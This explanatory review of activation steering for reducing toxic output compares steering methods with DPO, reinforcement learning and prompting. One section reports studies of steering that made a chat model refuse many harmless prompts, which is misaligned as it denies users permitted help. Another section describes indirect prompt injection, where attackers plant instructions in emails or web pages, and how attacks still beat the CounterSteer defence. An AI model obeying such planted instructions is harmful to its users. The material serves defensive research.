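Subtracting the full difference in means gives toxic activations the same average as non-toxic ones but leaves their spread unchanged. Suppose the first number takes the values 2, 3 and 4 on three toxic texts, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three non-toxic ones. The averages are 3 and 1, as before. Subtracting 2 turns the toxic values into 0, 1 and 2, which are twice as spread out as the non-toxic values. The map $0.5z - 0.5$ turns the original toxic values into 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the same as the non-toxic values.

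Linear-AcT, a method from researchers at Apple, fits a map like this for each number in the activation. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) developed it into LinEAS, which uses maps of the same form:

$$T(z) = \omega \odot z + b$$

where $z$ is an activation vector, $\omega$ and $b$ hold one learned number for each of its entries, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To measure how well a map works, the researchers sort the mapped toxic values of each entry, sort the non-toxic values, and average the squared differences between values of the same rank. In the example, this distance is 0 for the map and about 0.17 for plain subtraction.

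Linear-AcT and LinEAS differ mainly in how they are trained. Linear-AcT fits each layer's map separately, using a formula that gives the answer directly. But a change at layer 5 alters what layer 6 receives, so a map fitted to layer 6 of the unsteered model may no longer suit it. Linear-AcT can partly correct for this by fitting the layers in order with the earlier maps switched on. LinEAS trains all the maps together to minimise the total distance over all layers, so an early map can also adjust to its effects on later layers. For detoxification, the researchers trained LinEAS on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for 1,000 steps.

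LinEAS can also add a penalty that pulls $\omega$ towards 1 and $b$ towards 0. An entry does not change if its $\omega$ and $b$ reach those values, so training determines which layers and entries change. Rodríguez and colleagues report lower toxicity than with ITI or Linear-AcT while changing 100 to 1,000 times fewer entries. They tried each method at several places in the model and reported its best result. If they used the same prompts to choose the place and to compute the final scores, the scores will make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

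A transport map is fitted to toxic activations, but it still changes harmless ones if the operator leaves it on all the time. The map $0.5z - 0.5$ moves the harmless value of 1 to 0, as subtraction at a strength of 0.5 did. Subtracting the full difference would move it further, to −1. Avoiding this error altogether would require a way to decide when to steer, which the section "Can a model be steered only when it is about to do harm?" covers.

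### Feedback from layer to layer

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's layers like successive time steps in a control system, such as a thermostat. The error at layer $k$, $r_k$, is the average activation on the desired texts minus the average on the undesired ones, after steering at the earlier layers. Ordinary difference-in-means steering shifts activations in proportion to this error. Engineers call this proportional control, and it has a known weakness.

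Suppose each layer widens the gap between toxic and non-toxic averages by 0.1, and steering removes half of whatever gap it finds. The gap then settles at 0.2: steering halves it to 0.1, and the next layer brings it back to 0.2. Stronger steering leaves a smaller gap but is more likely to overshoot. PID steering (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds two terms:

$$u_k = K_p\, r_k + K_i\, S_k + K_d\, D_k$$

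The operator adds the vector $u_k$ at layer $k$. $S_k$ is the sum of the errors at all earlier layers, $D_k$ is the change in the error since the previous layer, and the three constants, called gains, set the weight of each term. The integral term, $K_i\, S_k$, grows as long as a gap persists. In the example, it would grow until it cancelled the extra 0.1 at each layer. By then it may have built up too much and pushed past the target. The derivative term, $K_d\, D_k$, slows the correction as the gap closes.

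Nguyen and colleagues proved that, under certain limits on the gains, the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. They also plotted the error in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Proportional steering left a constant error, the integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. Most language models of this size have only a few dozen layers, so a correction has few layers in which to settle, and the choice of gains matters a good deal. When the researchers varied the gains, toxicity in Gemma-2-2B fell sharply as $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. They set the gains one at a time and acknowledge that this may miss better combinations.

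The researchers compute the errors from averages over the training texts, and the resulting vectors are the same for every user and prompt. An unusually toxic prompt therefore gets the same push as a harmless one, although the word "feedback" may suggest that the method reacts to each prompt.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A difference in means can mix toxicity with other properties of the texts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them. An autoencoder first turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

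$$h = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

In this formula, the function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature contributes. If one feature stands for insults, its column can serve as a steering vector.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with about 25,000 features for GPT-2 and either 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma. They fed in a string of profane and derogatory words and noted which features activated most strongly and which responded to the most words. They then read automatically written descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving three to eight per layer. These features respond to abusive vocabulary,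 so subtracting them may do little about a politely worded threat.

The researchers tried two ways of using a feature. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, which removes only as much of its direction as the autoencoder found in that token. Constant steering subtracts $\alpha_f v_f$ from every token, where $v_f$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha_f$ is its highest activation in the autoencoder's training data multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. If the highest activation were 40, a strength of 1.5 would subtract $60 v_f$, even from tokens where the feature was inactive. Constant steering reduced toxicity more than ablation, but at strengths of 1.5 and above almost all of GPT-2's text became incoherent. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before.

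A bigger dictionary may split one broad feature for toxicity into several narrow ones, and Goyal and colleagues found that this made steering less effective. Training an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, and so far the benefit is doubtful. On AxBench, which tests a wide range of concepts, Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods.

### Single neurons

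The value vectors of a model's MLP neurons provide many ready-made steering directions. Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 with one of them, but they needed a probe trained on labelled comments to find it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap showed that researchers can choose neurons for steering without training anything or labelling texts.

One method uses the output vectors of neurons already in the model as steering vectors. It collects the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatically written description of the neuron, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picks the neurons that match the behaviour of interest. In tests on open-weight models, these neurons' output vectors steered about as well as vectors from trained methods. The neurons were less good at detection, where they generally beat keyword search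 but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Somebody first has to run the model on a lot of text and generate the descriptions, but an operator can reuse the results for any number of behaviours.

Shone and Dunlap found in their companion article that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An operator may therefore be able to apply a neuron's vector at a different layer, but would still need to test which layer and strength work best.

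The Neuron Persona Library suggests what can happen when neurons are steered without careful selection. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were large, the project used only one question, and another model labelled the replies without human checks. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the same prompts were batched differently, so a single reply is weak evidence of what a neuron does.

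### Who can steer a model?

All these methods require reading a model's activations to build the vector and editing them while the model runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can do both with a few lines of code. The company behind a closed model can do this too, but its ordinary API customers can only send and receive text.

LinEAS and trained vectors also require gradients, which take more memory than running the model, and autoencoder steering requires an autoencoder for that model and layer. Most vectors take little compute to apply, since each requires only one addition per token at each steered layer.

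An operator who controls the weights can also build simple kinds of steering into them. Subtracting the same vector from every token is equivalent to changing a constant in the layer, and removing a component is equivalent to editing the matrices that write to the residual stream. In a widely shared demonstration of a similar method, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by writing a program that directly edited the Qwen model's weights. ZhiW showed that the edit was equivalent to pushing activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. A model edited this way could run on standard software, and its users would need no access to the activations.

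## How far does steering reduce harmful output, compared with fine-tuning and prompting?

On pretrained models, the best steering methods reduce toxic text about as much as fine-tuning does, usually with some loss of quality. Telling these models not to be toxic hardly helps. Chat models are a harder test for steering because they have already had safety fine-tuning and can follow instructions. Steering still lowered toxicity in a small chat model, and in 2026 it protected several recent models against instructions hidden in documents. But in a broad comparison on chat models, prompting for a behaviour worked better than steering towards it.

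### Steering and DPO on the same prompts

Yang and colleagues studied how DPO works and also tried to match its effect without training. They used the same four pretrained models, challenge prompts and Detoxify scores as in their patching experiments, and compared DPO with two ways of changing activations. The simpler one subtracts the toxicity probe's direction from the residual stream at the last layer.

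The other method edits individual MLP neurons. It selects a large share of them, such as the 55% most strongly related to the probe, and changes each one's activation by 1%. A neuron that pushes the output towards toxicity becomes slightly weaker, and one that pushes away from it becomes slightly stronger. If $c_i$ is the neuron's contribution along the probe's direction, the edit replaces it with

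$$c_i' = c_i - 0.01\,|c_i|$$

Each edit is tiny, but the roughly 250,000 edits in Llama all push in the same direction. DPO's changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

| Treatment of Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | Log perplexity | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| Editing, 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
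| Editing, 80% of neurons | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

Editing 55% of the neurons lowered toxicity exactly as much as DPO and left the model's perplexity at about 7, while DPO raised it to about 15 (the table gives the logarithms). But editing lowered the F1 score by 13%, compared with 2% for DPO. The two quality measures can differ because perplexity here measures how well a model predicts existing Wikipedia text, while F1 depends on what the model writes. The lower F1 shows that the edited model writes differently even on harmless subjects, but it doesn't prove that the writing is worse.

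In the other three models, editing 55% of neurons also gave lower toxicity than DPO: 0.216 against 0.245 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.125 against 0.191 in Mistral-7B, and 0.203 against 0.210 in GPT-2 medium. F1 was 0.012 to 0.021 lower than after DPO.

This comparison somewhat favours editing. Yang and colleagues report several editing settings but only one DPO run, and they highlight the setting that competed best with DPO on the test prompts. A stronger DPO run might also have reduced toxicity further.

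Subtracting the probe direction achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction in harmful output, depending on the model. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments of Lee and colleagues, it achieved about 85%. Both teams steered only at the last layer, with a direction trained for classification, so these figures probably understate how much a single vector can reduce harmful output.

Editing can work without labelled comments. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between the average vectors of five obscene words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "peace". Editing 60% of neurons this way lowered toxicity to 0.258 in Llama and 0.162 in Mistral. Editing 80% lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.116 but raised its perplexity above 300, so this cruder direction requires more care than the probe in choosing how many neurons to edit.

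### Learning from 32 toxic sentences

Fine-tuning usually requires thousands of examples, so steering would be useful if it could get similar results from far fewer. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with LinEAS, their steering method, which fits adjustments at many layers together, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They compared it with a short prompt ("Continue the text in a non-toxic way:") and with reinforcement learning on the same small dataset. The reinforcement learning trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. To make it a strong baseline, the researchers gave it an advantage by rewarding it with scores from the same classifier they later used to grade the results.

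The table shows the share of outputs that the classifier flagged as toxic on TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity), a set of 2,546 difficult prompts.

| Model | Untreated | Prompt | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 23.1% | 21.0% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 13.4% | 12.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 18.6% | 15.7% | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 25.2% | 21.2% | 15.4% | 6.6% |

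Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with reinforcement learning. That is fair for ordinary RealToxicityPrompts, where the share of outputs flagged as toxic was 3.0% to 4.3% before intervention, 0.7% to 2.3% with LinEAS, and 0.8% to 2.0% with reinforcement learning. On TET, LinEAS came close to reinforcement learning only in Gemma. In the two 7B models, LinEAS removed less than 40% of the toxic outputs, while reinforcement learning removed nearly three-quarters. Some of that lead may come from reinforcement learning teaching the models what this classifier misses, which would not make the text less toxic to a reader.

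LinEAS did little damage to the models by the researchers' measures. MMLU scores fell by less than one point in every model, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by less than 0.7. Fitting LinEAS took about nine minutes, compared with 99 minutes for reinforcement learning. In the larger Qwen model, changing only about 1% of the activations kept most of the benefit and slightly improved the MMLU score.

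The prompt did little to reduce harmful output. On ordinary RealToxicityPrompts, it raised the share of output that was flagged in three of the four models. In the larger Qwen, that share rose from 3.9% to 6.8%. The models appear to be pretrained without instruction tuning, so they may have continued the instruction as text instead of following it.

The same experiments show that a toxicity score can be misleading on its own. Contrastive activation addition, which adds an averaged difference vector, cut the share of DeepSeek's outputs flagged as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.07% when applied at every layer. But perplexity rose above 1,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, slightly below guessing. The method did much less damage to the model when applied only at the middle layer, but it did not reduce toxicity there.

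### Comparing steering methods with one another

Nguyen and colleagues compared PID steering, which corrects errors that build up from layer to layer, with other kinds of steering on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A RoBERTa-based classifier and two language models, a small Llama chat model and the much larger QVQ-72B, graded the output. The table below gives the Llama model's figures. QVQ-72B's figures were slightly higher, and PID steering ranked first on those too. "Sequential mean shift", the method that came closest to PID steering, adds a difference in means at each layer after taking account of the steering at earlier layers.

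| Model and method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untreated | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 13.43% | 53.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20% | 5.35% | 51.7 |
| Sequential mean shift | 0.68% | 3.23% | 51.8 |
| PID steering | 0.51% | 2.90% | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 5.57% | 15.73% | 65.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.82% | 6.70% | 64.3 |
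| Sequential mean shift | 1.21% | 5.09% | 64.2 |
| PID steering | 0.72% | 4.36% | 64.5 |

ActAdd, the 2023 method that builds a vector from one pair of prompts, had almost no effect on toxicity in this comparison. Methods that average over many texts reduced it much more, so ActAdd's early results are a poor guide to what steering can do now.

PID steering had the lowest toxicity in both models, but its lead over the sequential mean shift is small compared with the variation between runs. On Gemma, the classifier flagged 0.51% of outputs as toxic with PID steering and 0.68% with the sequential mean shift, each ±0.21 points. The size of the improvement also depends on which grader is used. PID steering reduced toxic output about eightfold in both models according to the classifier, but 4.6-fold in Gemma and 3.4-fold in Llama according to the Llama judge. The judge flagged 2.9% of Gemma's steered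 outputs, nearly six times as many as the classifier did. Nguyen and colleagues did not test prompting or fine-tuning, so their results only compare steering methods with one another.

Even that ranking depends on how researchers implement each method. In the LinEAS experiments, applying contrastive activation addition at every layer reduced Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score to 27. In the PID experiments, a method of the same name left the score at 52 on what seems to be the same model.

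### Steering a model that has already been tuned

All these tests use models without safety fine-tuning, so they measure how well steering can replace it. Researchers have to steer a safety-tuned model to show that steering can remove the failures that fine-tuning leaves behind.

Goyal and colleagues compared steering with sparse-autoencoder features against DPO, supervised fine-tuning, a prompt, and two earlier detoxification methods, LM-Steer and ProFS. Their main experiments used pretrained GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on the 1,199 challenge prompts, with Detoxify scoring the continuations. On Gemma, subtracting a single feature's direction from every token at strengths of 1.5 and above lowered toxicity more than all the other methods, to 0.11 at the highest strength. Setting the feature to zero instead lowered Gemma's toxicity by only 0.05 to 0.08, less than DPO or LM-Steer did.

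GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations from each treatment as incoherent, somewhat incoherent or coherent. Gemma's ratings stayed high, but GPT-2's fell sharply, so its near-zero toxicity at the highest steering strengths is not a useful result.

They then steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders made for the pretrained version. Its toxicity was 0.31 before steering. Steering at layer 20 lowered this by 0.06 at the weakest and 0.19 at the strongest, and steering at layer 10 lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13.

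Steering can therefore remove toxicity that tuning left behind, at least in a small model from 2024. But the strongest steering brought the pretrained and tuned models to almost the same score, 0.11 and 0.12, although the tuned model started much lower. Yang and colleagues measured 0.488 for the untreated pretrained model with the same prompts and classifier. Tuning and steering may remove largely the same toxic text, in which case their benefits would not fully add up.

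Goyal and colleagues did not report fluency scores for the tuned model or test the rival methods on it. This omits the most important comparison, because a tuned model is the kind most likely to follow a simple instruction to stay civil. They did ask the tuned model about the history of swearwords and the harm done by slurs, while steering only the tokens that activated a toxicity feature. The model could still answer, although it sometimes censored or garbled the swearwords and slurs.

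The starting score of 0.31 comes from the challenge prompts, so it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The experiment also did not test whether steering stops a tuned model from helping with a crime.

### Protecting agents from hidden instructions

Recent evidence on tuned models concerns a different kind of harm, indirect prompt injection. An AI agent may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page, as if they came from its user. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a steering defence against this, tested on five models with 8 billion to 106 billion parameters.

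For each model, Russinovich computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations when the model followed a planted instruction and when it resisted. Before using a direction, he checked that it causes the behaviour. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer planted instructions, and adding it should make the model follow more. Gemma already followed every planted instruction in this check, so it could not follow more. Some directions separated the two kinds of case very well but failed the test because they had no effect on behaviour.

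CounterSteer then subtracts the direction at every token of text that came from a tool, such as an email, while the model processes it. It doesn't steer the user's words or the model's answer. The operator needs no detector, because the software already tracks which text came from outside. Toxicity is harder to target this way, since any part of a conversation may lead to a toxic answer.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel planning, with 180 attack cases. The last column shows how many harmless tasks the model completed with the defence, as a share of the number it completed without the defence.

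| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CounterSteer | Harmless tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The Llama result is the weakest, because that model completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks even without a defence. For the other models, attacks fall sharply and the drawbacks are modest.

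Russinovich also compared CounterSteer with other defences. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, from a separate set of runs.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | – |
| Prompt that marks outside text as data | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Prompt with a reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2 (filter) | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| AGRI (probe that triggers extra reasoning) | 6.2% | 78.0% |
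| PIGuard (filter) | 1.1% | 58.2% |

Prompts did poorly here even though the model can follow instructions, which is unsurprising because the attacker also gives it instructions. The defences that stopped more attacks than CounterSteer also made the agent much less useful.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as steering. SecAlign, which trains the model with DPO to ignore planted instructions, allowed 9 successful attacks out of 180, compared with 12 for CounterSteer and 62 with no defence. The difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance, and the model still completed about as many harmless tasks with SecAlign as with CounterSteer. But CounterSteer did much worse against attacks that change only one detail of the agent's action, such as the recipient of a message. When an automated search tried many wordings of these attacks, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 18 cases against CounterSteer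 and in 1 of 18 against SecAlign. SecAlign had an advantage because its training included the same families of wording.

Russinovich traced the weakness to where the model decides to use the attacker's detail. CounterSteer acts on the activations for the outside text, before the model has made that decision, so its vector can't suppress it. Linear probes could not detect the decision in those activations. They detected it only once the model was writing the detail, and steering at that point didn't help either.

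CounterSteer also fails when the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says. On gpt-oss-20b, all the attacks that still succeeded in the main AgentDojo test were of this kind. Arguably the model is then following the user's instructions correctly, and the operator needs other controls on which instructions in documents the agent may follow.

The defence was less effective against an attacker that kept rewriting its text after seeing how the defended agent responded. Given up to six rounds, this attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 17.5% of the time with the defence and 67.3% without it. Prompt-based defences mostly failed under the same attack.

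Steering also made the model worse at using the steered text. When Russinovich put test questions inside a steered passage, gpt-oss-20b's arithmetic was unaffected, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and its score for following instructions precisely fell by 15.2 points. Two random directions of the same size caused more failures on AgentDojo's harmless tasks than the real steering direction did, so much of the damage seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

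### When prompting works better

AxBench reports the least favourable results for steering. Wu and colleagues built it to compare methods across hundreds of concepts instead of a single behaviour. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions.

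A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gains nothing by pushing the concept so hard that the text becomes incoherent. The researchers chose each steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

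Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, which the researchers had developed themselves, was competitive with these two. It trains a steering vector with gradient descent instead of computing it from averages. Sparse autoencoders did worse than plain differences in means, even though the concepts tested came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features.

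Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were badly labelled. A language model had written the feature descriptions, and some may not match what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best-matching features and, in the full version of the method, screened them for their effect on the model's output. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features, each at its own strength, scored about as well on several forums as Wu and colleagues' LoRA fine-tuning.

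Prompting still did better than steering. The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and the new ones seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, and fine-tuning might have too. But the gap between steering and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed, which suggests that well-chosen features produce the right subject and that the remaining losses are in fluency or in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

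### Why the results disagree

Results for prompting differ largely because some models can follow instructions and others can't. Prompting was nearly useless on the pretrained models in the LinEAS tests, but it beat every other method on the tuned models in AxBench. Comparisons made on pretrained models are therefore a poor guide for an operator with a chat model, because they make prompting look worse than it is. The exception is when other text in the conversation counteracts the prompt, as in prompt injection.

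AxBench also tests a different task from detoxification. Steering must add a particular concept to an answer that still fits the question, whereas a model can avoid toxicity by writing almost anything else. A vector that only loosely steers the model away from insults could do well on a toxicity test but fail on AxBench. AxBench is therefore weak evidence about detoxification, though it does show that steering can do worse than prompting.

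Gemma withstood strong steering far better than GPT-2 Small, but Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Gemma is newer, is much larger, or has a different type of autoencoder.

Finally, the same model could score well on some of the studies' quality measures and badly on others. Goyal and colleagues found that at the steering strength where nearly all of GPT-2's continuations were incoherent, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was mostly unchanged, falling by at most about 6%. AxBench would have scored each of those incoherent continuations 0. On the seven benchmarks, as on MMLU, the model chooses between given answers. The LinEAS and PID experiments rely mainly on MMLU and perplexity, so their reports of little damage are less reassuring than a good fluency rating would be.

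## Why does suppressing toxicity damage other abilities?

Steering against toxicity makes a model worse at other things for three main reasons. Strong steering can move activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. The steering vector usually represents more than toxicity, so subtracting it also suppresses related content. And constant steering affects every token, although few need it. Stronger steering worsens all three problems, and the damage tends to grow faster than the benefit.

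### Activations that later layers never saw

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that an activation steered with a random vector has zero probability of matching one that a prompt could produce. The proof starts from a randomly initialised model and extends to trained ones. This result alone explains little of the damage, because even steering too weak to change a single word of output would fail to produce a match. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The damage depends more on how far the steered activation is from those points than on whether it misses them.

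*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie near a surface in activation space, and that the further steering pushes an activation from that surface, the less reliably the rest of the model decodes it. The paper doesn't assume a particular shape for the surface.

Simple geometry gives one reason to expect such a decline. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose steering adds a vector at right angles to the stream, with $\eta$ times the stream's length. Rescaling then multiplies everything that was in the stream before by

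$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}$$

At a steering strength of $\eta = 0.1$, the original content shrinks by 0.5%. It shrinks by 11% at 0.5 and by 29% at 1. When $\eta$ is small, doubling it roughly doubles the steering effect but quadruples this loss.

None of this depends on what the vector represents, so random vectors should do damage too. In Russinovich's tests of CounterSteer, two random directions caused more failures on harmless tasks than the real one did. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that write protein sequences, adding a direction for poisonous proteins lowered predicted toxicity, but so did removing it, a sign that steering was disrupting the model generally.

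### What else a toxicity vector contains

A difference in means can pick up a dialect along with toxicity. Suppose 30% of the toxic texts and 10% of the non-toxic ones are in a certain dialect (invented figures), and that writing in this dialect adds a vector $d$ to the activations. If $t$ is the part of the difference that comes from toxicity itself, the steering vector is

$$v = t + (0.3 - 0.1)\,d = t + 0.2\,d$$

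Subtracting $v$ at a strength of 5 would then push every activation away from the dialect by all of $d$. Such an imbalance is quite plausible, because the classifier that Ghimire tested rated African-American English as more toxic than standard American English, and labels with that bias would pass it on to the vector. The model could also get worse at writing medical notes about abuse or court testimony that quotes a threat, because these share much of their vocabulary with abusive text. This is a prediction based on how researchers build the vectors. Toxicity scores wouldn't reveal the problem, and with a biased classifier, losing the dialect would improve the score.

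Individual words provide more direct evidence of overlap. Yang and colleagues listed the words promoted by the MLP neurons most closely aligned with their toxicity probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest neuron promotes "rubbish" and "garbage" along with obscenities, and another promotes "waste", "trash" and "junk". One in Mistral-7B promotes "girls", "women" and "dating" as well as "porn". Writing about recycling or relationships requires many of the same words.

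A model may also rely on the toxicity direction to recognise abuse, so removing it could leave the model less able to identify when a user is describing a threat. Goyal and colleagues saw a milder problem when their steered model garbled slurs in answers about them.

Other behaviours overlap too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering one safety-related behaviour changed others. The two methods that most efficiently made models refuse harmful requests also changed the models' social behaviour in every case. The side effects depended on the steering vector as well as the goal. Of two methods meant to stop Llama-3.1-8B inventing facts, one also made the model contradict its source text less often, and the other more often.

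*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the angles between steering vectors with the measured side effects for seven behaviours in four chat models, and found that the angles were only a modest guide to the effects. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of length 10 along one moves the activation 3 along the other. But the later layers can respond to a small overlap strongly or not at all, so the side effects have to be measured.

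### A constant push on harmless text

The clearest early demonstration of capability loss came from steering refusal rather than toxic wording. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a firebomb. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. From these, they chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals when amplified, and held its activation at 10 or 12 regardless of the input.

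They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead the model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
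| Successful attacks over several messages | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |

Raising the feature from 10 to 12 increased refusal of unsafe prompts by about 5 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 23 points. The safety prompt had almost no effect on the three accuracy tests, though it caused more over-refusal on XSTest than steering did.

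The steered model's accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and it chose option C far more often than the other options. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the model had started to refuse exam questions, which could have explained the lower accuracy, and found no refusals.

They also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety. Accuracy fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the losses don't seem specific to safety. When the researchers repeated the refusal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

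Over-refusal is an especially serious problem because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and the WildGuard rates applied, holding the feature at 10 would stop about 32 more harmful requests and refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones. The number of extra refusals would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary harmless requests are less confusing than WildGuard's, but it would have to be much lower for the steering to be worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier is unsure about a prompt. The section "Can a model be steered only when it is about to do harm?" covers such methods.

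### How damage grows with strength

Yang and colleagues published results for two strengths of their simplest steering method, which subtracts the toxicity probe's direction at the last layer. They chose the lower strength to preserve text quality, and the higher one shows the effect of steering more strongly. Each cell below gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column gives the same figures for DPO.

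| Model | No steering | Chosen strength | Higher strength | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 22 | 0.310 / 24 | 0.250 / 28 | 0.210 / 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 7 | 0.335 / 15 | 0.267 / 34 | 0.241 / 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 100 | 0.260 / 250 | 0.251 / 281 | 0.245 / 172 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 6 | 0.350 / 9 | 0.319 / 14 | 0.191 / 7 |

In Llama, steering at the chosen strength of 2 lowers toxicity by 0.161 and roughly doubles perplexity. Raising the strength from 2 to 3 more than doubles perplexity again but lowers toxicity by only another 0.068. The other models show the same pattern. For each unit of toxicity removed, the logarithm of perplexity rises two and a half to five times as much in the second step as in the first. In Gemma, the second step does further damage but removes almost no additional toxicity.

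This method steers at the last layer, which leaves few or no later layers to process the altered activations incorrectly. Most of the damage must therefore come from the push's direct effect on the word probabilities. Wikipedia contains hardly any toxicity to remove, so the perplexity figures mainly measure how a constant push affects harmless text.

Two steering strengths per model are too few to show the exact shape of the relationship, and Hewitt's four-task vector suggests it may not always be smooth.

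### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

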